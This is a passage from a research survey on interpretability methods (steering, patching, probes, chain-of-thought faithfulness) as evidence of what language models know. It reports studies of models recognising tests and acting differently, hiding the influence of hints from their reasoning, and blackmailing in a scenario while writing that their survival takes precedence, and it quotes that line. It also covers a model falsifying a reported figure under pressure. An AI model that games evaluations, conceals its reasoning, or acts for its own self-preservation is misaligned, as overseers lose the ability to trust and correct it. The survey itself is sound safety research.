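| Direction added to a harmless request | Effect on the request itself | Effect on the question about harm |
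|---|---|---|
| None | The model usually complies | The model should answer "No" |
| Harmfulness | More refusals | Answers shift to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | More refusals | Answers generally stay at "No" |

A direction related to harm explains both "Certainly" and the refusals, whereas a general push towards agreement or towards refusal would explain only one of them. The refusal direction might encode little more than a tendency to produce words of refusal. The two directions also act as controls for each other, since merely disturbing the hidden state should not have opposite effects on the same question.

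The harmfulness direction might still track dangerous-sounding topics instead of actual harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. The refused harmless requests are some evidence against this. They come from a test set of safe requests that models tend to refuse, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, and the model's internal states at the end of these requests grouped with those for other harmless requests.

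The harmful requests that a model accepts are the most relevant cases for a knowing-doing gap. In Llama 2, many of these requests still had hidden states closer to the harmful group, but this signal was not enough to make the model refuse. Zhao and colleagues describe the signal as the model's "internal belief" that the request is harmful. The steering results support a narrower reading, that the models can use the steered direction to answer a question about harm.

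### Changing whether a model treats the situation as a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a safety test, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so in the chain of thought, and acting on it. The paper cites 2025 steering experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which changing the internal representation of being tested changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

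*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's internal recognition of a test affects how often it says it is being tested. The researchers trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, then steered the models along the probes' directions. Steering made two versions of the open model Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 say more often that they were being tested. The size of the effect depended on the model, and at some layers and strengths a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 returned empty replies. The researchers measured what the models wrote about being tested, so the result does not establish that the models behaved more safely.

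Such effects may also be less specific than they look. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, using directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many components. Directions related to scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) raised the model's awareness of being tested, but directions related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised it by a similar amount. If the researchers had tried only the scheming directions, they might have concluded that scheming and test awareness are specially linked.

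Changing the prompt can also have a larger effect than changing the hidden state. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that outputs a marker more often when the text presents the situation as a test. Adding a line that said the scenario was not a test reduced the marker almost to zero, while steering vectors reduced it less. A weak steering result may therefore only mean that the vector poorly reproduced the change the prompt makes in the model.

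Recent work on commercial models has changed their text or read their hidden states. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Because the intervention changed the written reasoning, it leaves open what happens when a model recognises a test but does not write that it has.

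Anthropic has looked for signs that its own models recognise tests without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so. According to The Decoder, this happened in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in most of them the model almost never said it was being tested. Like a probe, these descriptions do not show whether the recognition affected behaviour.

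A later measure from Anthropic tries to connect a model's awareness of being tested with its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on testing that model. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found that internal readouts connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. The 43% figure is based on the judge's interpretation of what the model did, without a comparison to the choice it would have made without the awareness.

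A small experiment on a related model makes that comparison by changing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one artificial task. The added line could work through a representation of being tested, or it could act as an instruction to behave well. Someone with access to the model's weights could distinguish these explanations by keeping the line in the prompt, removing the test-awareness direction from the hidden states, and checking whether the model takes the shortcut more often than when a random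 direction is removed.

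## How intervention experiments can mislead

Changing a hidden state may alter a model's behaviour even though the model doesn't normally use the information involved, or it may have no effect even though the model relies on that information. In the second case, a researcher who removes the information and sees no effect may wrongly conclude that the model had it but ignored it.

### Patching one direction can activate an unused pathway

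Patching a whole hidden state does not show which part of it mattered, so researchers often patch a single direction instead. For a direction v of length 1, a target state h and a donor state d:

h′ = h + (v·d − v·h)v

The patch gives the target the donor's score along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to adjust v until the patch changes the model's answers in the intended way.

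*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later step uses it. The second affects the answer but is 0 for every input. The target's hidden state is (−1, 0) and the donor's is (1, 0).

| What the researcher patches | Patched state | Effect on the answer |
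|---|---|---|
| First number only | (1, 0) | None |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | None |
| Direction v = (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | The second number rises from 0 to 1, so the answer can change |

In the last row, the donor scores 0.71 along v and the target scores −0.71. The patch multiplies the difference, 1.41, by v, which is (0.71, 0.71), and so adds (1, 1) to the target. It reads the property from the first number and writes it into the second, although the model has no connection between them. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

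They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences like "Mary and John were in the shop, and John handed the milk to" with "Mary". According to earlier work, some attention steps pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the feedforward step in layer 8 contributes very little. A matrix compresses that step's 3,072 intermediate numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the intermediate state cannot affect anything later.

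Makelov and colleagues searched both the intermediate numbers of this step and the hidden state after layer 8 for a direction carrying the name-order signal. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name. The figures in brackets are the shares of answers that changed to the wrong name.

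| What they patched | Inside the feedforward step | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| The best direction found | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

Makelov and colleagues found that most of a direction's effect inside the feedforward step came from the part that cannot influence the output, and that patching the step's whole activation had no such effect. In the hidden state, the direction kept nearly all of its effect when they removed the disconnected part. They could identify that part only approximately, as whatever the three attention heads that copy the name cannot read. They also found directions inside the feedforward step that had an effect when patched, even after they replaced the step's weights with random matrices.

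They report a similar result for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction could make the model replace one fact with another, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. Such patches are roughly equivalent to a known method of editing facts by making a small change to the weights. This could explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

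### The reply, and what remains disputed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test of removing the disconnected part and checking whether the effect shrinks would also rule out directions that everyone accepts as real.

Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a component that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing this component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a target input of 1 and a donor input of 5, patching the third number gives an output of 5, while patching along the remaining component gives 1.8,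 only 20% of the change from 1 to 5.

That figure depends on how the remaining part is scaled. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along the subspace that the remaining part spans, which means rescaling that part to length 1. The patch then gives 5, and the third number passes. But the illusory direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) passes too, because the network has a single output and the remaining part of every direction lies along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third number does. So the test can't separate the two in this network on either scale. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal.

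Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that a real representation will usually have a disconnected part, because inputs make hidden states vary along certain directions and nothing forces these to avoid the directions that later steps ignore. They also regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and report changing about 85% in some of their own work. They add that each direction in the experiment on facts was trained on a single pair of facts, so it would probably not work for others. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, and three components with an effect of this size could change it.

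The two groups mostly agree on the name-order measurements. Wu and colleagues changed 70% of answers by patching a direction in the hidden state after layer 8, and 4% by patching one inside the feedforward step. The groups disagree about whether a patch that depends on a disconnected part reveals something about the model. Makelov and colleagues expect a direction that can be patched this way in every feedforward step between two communicating components, and find it implausible that all these steps take part. Their strongest point seems to be the random-weights result, because a method that works whatever the weights are provides no evidence about what the model learned.

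Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that the problem can arise without a disconnected direction. English verbs don't change with the subject's gender, so a competent model should not use gender to choose between "is" and "are". But in a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, the researchers trained a patch that made gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The patch linked a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. Their method rotated the hidden state and applied a linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates.

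The same method also supported a more plausible feature. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and patching two dimensions seemed to control whether it carries a one. Without the carry, its answer to 27 + 64 would be 81 instead of 91. When Sutter and colleagues deleted those two dimensions, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needed the two dimensions to add, even though patching them could control its answer.

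### States that the model does not normally reach

In the two-number example, no input produces the patched state (0, 1). Steering can have the same problem. Adding 1 to the second number changes the answer, but it puts the network in a state that it never enters on its own. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Grant and colleagues that distinguishes harmless changes, along directions that later steps ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive.

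Makelov and colleagues saw such a change in GPT-2 Small. The feedforward step's output along the direction that later attention heads read varied little with name order before the patch, but strongly and with the opposite sign after it.

Researchers can check whether an intervention puts a model in an unnatural state by comparing edited states with those that real inputs produce, but this won't catch every case. For example, patching a model as it processes a sentence about a woman may produce a state that the model often reaches from sentences with plural subjects, but does not reach from that sentence without the patch.

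### When removing information has no effect

Suppose two numbers in a hidden state are both 1 when a message describes a hazard and 0 otherwise, and the model answers YES if their sum is above 0.5. When the message describes a hazard, setting only one of them to zero leaves the sum at 1, so the answer stays YES. A researcher who zeroes them one at a time will see no effect either time, although the answer depends entirely on the two together.

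Later layers may also make up for a removal, which is another reason the small loss in the addition experiment is not conclusive. Makelov and colleagues cite a study by McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which disabling one component activated others that are normally inactive. In GPT-2 Small, earlier work on the name task had found backup attention heads that behave somewhat like the heads that copy the name.

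Using linear probes to remove a property can also miss a non-linear copy of it. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when the property is present and (0, 1) or (0, −1) when it is absent, with all four pairs equally common. The linear probe with the lowest log loss gives every case a probability of one half, so the method removes nothing. A later layer can still recover the property by squaring the first number.

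Removing a probe's direction from a model's activations can erase too much information as well as too little. If plural subjects mostly occur near other plural nouns in the probe's training data, the direction may mix the subject's number with that of nearby nouns. Removing it could then change the model's behaviour by erasing information about the nearby nouns rather than the subject.

### How reliable removal and replacement methods are

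Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of failure in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They tested interventions on BERT using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". An ideal intervention on the subject's grammatical number would leave the nearby noun's number unchanged.

They checked each edit with separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two properties were independent. These probes read the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the nearby noun's number with 88.4%. Each method received three scores:

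- Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output for the target property comes to the intended one. If an edit is meant to make a singular subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" 90%, completeness is 0.90. After a removal, the probe should give each value 50%. If it still gives "singular" 85%, it is 0.35 away from one half, and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.30.
- Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the probe's output for the other property. It is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.
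- Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method that does nothing scores badly despite perfect selectivity.

The table gives the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property by deleting linear directions repeatedly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
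| RLACE | Removes the property by deleting a small linear subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switches the property using the directions from INLP | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the property using a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Switches the property using a non-linear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Switches the property using a non-linear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

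The three methods with non-linear probes were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The removal methods were usually the least reliable. Elazar and colleagues used one of them, INLP, for amnesic probing, so these scores bear directly on the argument that if removing a property changes nothing, the model does not use it.

The completeness scores may understate how well removal works, however. English subjects are always singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to the state after a removal, and the validation probes were not trained on such states. The score also falls when a probe gives confident answers unrelated to the true number, even though the information is gone. Canby and colleagues suggest that the scores are probably low because these states have no natural counterpart.

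More reliable methods generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb, and at most of the strengths tested, AlterRep reduced the model's accuracy from 98.6% to near zero. A study that used only a weak removal method could therefore underestimate how much a model depends on a property. The experiment covers one model from 2018 and one grammatical task with two properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same three scores to Llama 3 8B Instruct and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and reports perfect completeness for its own method.

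### A causal match for almost any algorithm

Patching experiments often test a whole hypothesis about how a model solves a task. In the name task, the hypothesis might be an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. The test, which belongs to a framework called causal abstraction, works as follows:

1. Train an alignment map, an invertible function that turns the hidden state into new coordinates, and assign some of these to the algorithm's intermediate variable.
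2. Run the model on two prompts and copy those coordinates from one run to the other.
3. Convert the result back into a hidden state and let the model finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and count how often the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

Distributed alignment search looks for an algorithm's variables in a model's hidden state, using a map that only rotates that state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm that solves the task matches the model perfectly. The proof assumes that the model solves the task, that the possible inputs are countable, and that the model has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that, in every layer, different inputs give different hidden states and each possible output can be produced from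 some hidden state.

The proof uses the fact that every prompt has its own hidden state. A complex enough map can therefore, in effect, identify the prompts, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose a hidden state that makes the model give that answer. The match is then little evidence of how the model normally reaches its answer.

In experiments on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, a non-linear map aligned the models perfectly with the name-order algorithm even when their weights were random. It also aligned the two smallest models with the algorithm, although they never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map aligned it almost perfectly with the algorithm from the start. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their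 scores rose roughly with the model's performance.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data. Even a non-linear map scored only about 50% on one of the algorithms tested on a small network, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the permissive result and tentatively concludes that a system with any such mapping implements the algorithm, because the mapping allows someone to control the system in principle. That may be a reasonable definition of implementation, but it is too weak for claims about what a model uses or knows, because an untrained network would also qualify.

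Interventions, like probes, therefore depend on an assumption about the form information takes in the model. A researcher who permits any map can find almost anything. Restricting the map to linear functions helps, but the researcher may then miss information in another form, and the restriction does not rule out false matches, as the example of gender and verbs shows.

### What a convincing intervention reports

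Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce. For an intervention, the evidence should include:

- The layer, token position, number of directions and strength of the edit, and the data the researchers used to choose them.
- Results on new examples with different wording, names or facts.
- The share of answers that changed, as well as the change in the output margin. GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name fell by 46.7% while only 4.2% of its answers changed.
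- The effect of random edits of the same size, and of patching the whole hidden state. If one direction has a large effect and the whole state has none, the patch may have activated an unused pathway.
- The result of the same search on an untrained model, or for a rule that the model cannot plausibly follow, such as choosing the verb by gender.
- A comparison of the edited hidden states with those that real inputs produce.
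- Scores from separate probes, including non-linear ones, for the target property and for properties that the edit should leave alone. If a removal had no effect, the researchers should also probe later layers and try removing several possible copies together.
- Results for both switching the property and removing it, since one shows what can control the behaviour and the other what the behaviour depends on.
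- The class of probes or maps that the method allowed, with results for a simpler and a more complex class.

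## Chain-of-thought statements as evidence that a model knew

The other kind of evidence that a model knew something is a statement in its chain of thought that it then acted against. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers writes "Deleting these logs would hide the error from the auditors, which is wrong", and then deletes the logs. Most readers would conclude that the model knew it was doing wrong.

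### Three readings of a written sentence

The sentence about the logs could be any of the following:

- A report. The model had computed a judgment about deleting the logs, the sentence expresses it, and the same judgment would appear if someone asked in another way.
- A working step. Whatever produced the sentence, later tokens depend on it, and a different sentence could have led to a different action.
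- Text that fits the context. Accounts of wrongdoing often include a moment of doubt, so a model trained on many of them may write one here, without any separate judgment and without any effect on the action.

A chain-of-thought statement is direct evidence that the model knew only if it is a report. A report can also be a step in the model's reasoning. If this statement was such a step, it probably made the deletion less likely but didn't prevent it.

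A sentence in the chain of thought is available to every later step of generation, unlike some of the information that probes find. But it may have little effect on those steps, and the action may have a cause that isn't in the text. Models also usually choose tokens partly at random, so a sentence that appears in one run may be missing from the next.

### Whether models mention what changed their answers

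Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that can influence the model's answer, then checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the early work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them.

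Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with six types of hints. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints more often mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and six times with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of text. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. As a second measure, Young searched the chains of thought for keywords and passed unclear cases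 to a panel of three other models.

| Content of the hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Question metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
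| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

According to Claude Sonnet 4, the models acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints overall. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation.

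The rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then claims to reach the same answer independently would pass a keyword search, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint might reject it. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first among the 12 models on the second measure and seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Added text can also change an answer by accident. If the new answer happens to be the hinted one, the case counts as influenced by the hint, and a chain of thought that correctly doesn't mention the hint counts as unfaithful.

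Young also found keywords related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, and suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one of four options, and a short answer to such a question rarely lists everything the model considered.

These experiments start with a known cause of a model's answer and measure how often the chain of thought omits it. They show that a chain of thought can look complete without mentioning the decisive influence. So if a model writes an objection and proceeds anyway, the reason it proceeded may not appear in the text. The experiments do not test whether the sentences that do appear are true, and the claim that a model knew something is based on such a sentence.

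A chain of thought can carry the influence of a hint that it never mentions. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint swayed a 14-billion-parameter model, and chose one chain of thought for each that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the opening sentences of each chain after the same question without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. Across their chains of thought, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

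### Decisions that a probe can read before the reasoning

If a model has settled on an action before it writes anything, its written reasons may be rationalisations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think* on decisions about whether to call an external tool. They used the open reasoning models Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B and the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL, in which only some requests need a tool.

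Linear probes on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool. The best layer reached an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early predictions agreed with those at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

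This shows that the action was predictable, but not that the model had already decided. Someone who sees a long multiplication problem can predict, before a student has read it, that the student will use a calculator. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, so the prompt alone makes a call unlikely. A classifier trained only on the prompt text would show how much of the probes' score comes from such cues.

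Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models, using the average hidden state before reasoning in runs with a tool call minus the average in runs without one. The table shows how often the action flipped at the strongest setting, out of 100 examples per case.

| Model | Benchmark | From no call to a call | From a call to no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 53% | 26% |
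| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 79% | 58% |

Adding a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the actions. But the researchers added the steering vector both while the model read the prompt and while it generated its reply, so the vector could have changed the final choice instead of an early decision. By the paper's formula, the vector was also 12 times the average difference between the two groups of runs (30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL), which probably takes the hidden states outside their normal range.

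The steered models' reasoning is more informative. One user asked a model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models classified the changes in the reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, and in 53 of these Qwen3-4B mainly invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. A model can therefore write fluent reasons for an action even when steering caused it.

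The reasoning may still have had an effect. The same steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of cases with reasoning switched on and 29% with it off. The written reasoning may have helped the steering affect the action, or the extra tokens may have given the steering more chances to work.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked how GPT-OSS-20B chose its moves in a small grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, and its preferred move changed six times on average before settling. In 753 decisions, the reasoning text explicitly committed to a move. The model's preference had nearly always settled before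 that sentence, typically 523 tokens earlier. So although the model usually stated its choice late, the choice developed during the reasoning.

A probe can also detect the word a model is about to write rather than its decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. They probed it just before its reasoning first named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. The probe predicted the candidate about to appear with 96.6% accuracy, but the final answer with only 22.1%, against 18.6% for guessing. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate. This problem matters little for a probe placed before the reasoning, since the tool call comes much later, but it could explain near-perfect scores just before the action.

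### Models that name an objection and proceed

The best-known example of a model acting against its own written objection comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models harmless business goals and then created a conflict, for example by having the company change direction, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that frontier models acknowledged in their reasoning that they were committing an ethical violation and went ahead with it. In one scenario, a model can blackmail a man called Kyle by threatening to reveal his affair. When Macar and colleagues ran this scenario on four open models, the reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

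In these cases, the objection was in the model's context when it chose, and someone monitoring the text could have seen it and intervened. On its own, however, the text does not show that the model would make the same judgment in another setting, or that the objection affected the choice. A scenario about a threatened AI with a secret to exploit resembles fiction, in which characters often voice scruples and then override them.

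Looking only at runs that ended in blackmail is also misleading. Suppose a model commits blackmail in 40 of 100 runs where it writes an objection, and in 80 of 100 runs where it doesn't. Someone who reads only those 40 runs will say that the model ignored its own objection, although the objection may have halved the rate. To find out whether it did, researchers also need to count objections in the runs where the model didn't commit blackmail.

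*AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned behaviour in agents, notes that earlier work found models acting without any apparent understanding of their situation. Its evaluation therefore checks separately whether a model's reasoning shows awareness of an opportunity to misbehave, and whether it shows that the model recognises that taking the opportunity would be inappropriate.

### Deleting or altering the sentence

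If a model relies on a sentence in its chain of thought, changing that sentence should change what follows. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing them. Paraphrasing checks whether the model hides information in its exact wording, since a paraphrase would remove that information. They found little sign of this, because models mostly reached the original answer more often as they paraphrased more of the text.

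*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) treats an answer that stays the same without the reasoning as a sign that the model wrote its reasoning after the fact. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions this finding, which came from a single family of models. A model that can answer a question directly will give the same answer with or without reasoning, so the measure partly reflects ability.

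In their grid world, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another in which the model had made a different move. On average, the model gave the move that matched the pasted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move for that prompt 0.13 to 0.17. In a second kind of edit, they added a sentence asserting that the model's second most probable move was correct. This changed the model's choice in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Edits to a hidden state from which a probe could read how decided the model was had much less effect.

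Text can therefore strongly influence an action. But the added sentence named a move, and the researchers forced a choice immediately afterwards, so the model may have copied that move. A remark that an action is wrong leaves the model more to work out.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested whether correct reasoning can make up for a corrupted instruction in a model that controls a robot. When the model wrote its reasoning from the corrupted instruction, its success rate fell by 85.8 points to 11.5%. Supplying the correct reasoning while keeping the corrupted instruction raised it to 59.3%, though the researchers had expected to recover nearly all of the loss. The reasoning strongly affected the robot's actions, but the instruction also affected them by other routes.

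### Resampling from that point

Handwritten edits can mislead because a model may disregard a sentence it would not have written itself. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other runs had effects close to zero. They then had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Everything the model computes next depends on the prompt and the text so far, so two continuations from the same point differ only in that sentence and in the random choices that follow.

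Resampling can also measure how much a sentence matters:

1. Keep the text up to the sentence and let the model continue from there many times.
2. Sort the continuations by whether the content of the sentence appears again, because models often repeat an idea that someone has removed.
3. Compare how often each outcome occurs when the content stays away with how often it occurs after the original sentence.

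Macar and colleagues started from 20 runs per model that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. They measured differences in outcomes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For sentences about self-preservation, it was about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes and a blackmail rate near 50%, that corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, taking one to four attempts before they stopped reappearing. Sentences that formed a plan, such as deciding to email Kyle, had more influence.

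The paper concludes that self-preservation doesn't meaningfully drive the blackmail, but its experiment supports only the narrower claim that the sentences about self-preservation contribute little. Removing those sentences leaves the prompt unchanged, and the situation it describes could still push the model towards blackmail without the model writing about it. The same test for an ethical objection would compare how often the model proceeds after writing the objection with how often it proceeds when the objection never appears.

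### Asking the model directly

A model's report should agree with what it answers when asked separately. Reblitz-Richardson tested each model on 248 scenarios, with two calls per scenario. In one call, the model acts as a person in the scenario and replies only with an option's letter. In the other, it reads the same facts about that person and explains which option is right.

In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait was 38 minutes, and she needs to report less than 30 to get a bonus that would save her job. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that she should enter the true figure, but when it acted as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. When the bonus and the threat to her job were removed, in most runs the model no longer entered the false figure. In one in five of the scenarios that passed the screening, the model took an action it had judged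 wrong, which was more often than in versions without the pressure.

This is better evidence of a judgment than one sentence in a chain of thought, because the researcher repeated the runs and excluded cases where the judgment was unstable. But the model reasoned before judging and had to act at once, so the lack of reasoning may explain part of the gap between its judgments and its actions. The two models with a gap, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, made choices closer to their own judgments when they reasoned about the stakes before acting. Reasoning also moved OLMo-3 towards following a written rule in scenarios where the rule harmed someone else, so the judgment may partly reflect which rule the scenario states. Three other models showed no detectable gap. One of them, Tulu 3, starts from the same pretrained weights as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the gap depends on later training.

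In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), models that had broken a constraint to reach a target later judged their own runs. GPT-5.5 rated 14 of its 17 misaligned runs as unethical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated 31 of its 35 that way. The models can evidently recognise the violation when asked, but this does not show that they recognised it while acting. It would also help to know how often each model rates harmless runs as unethical.

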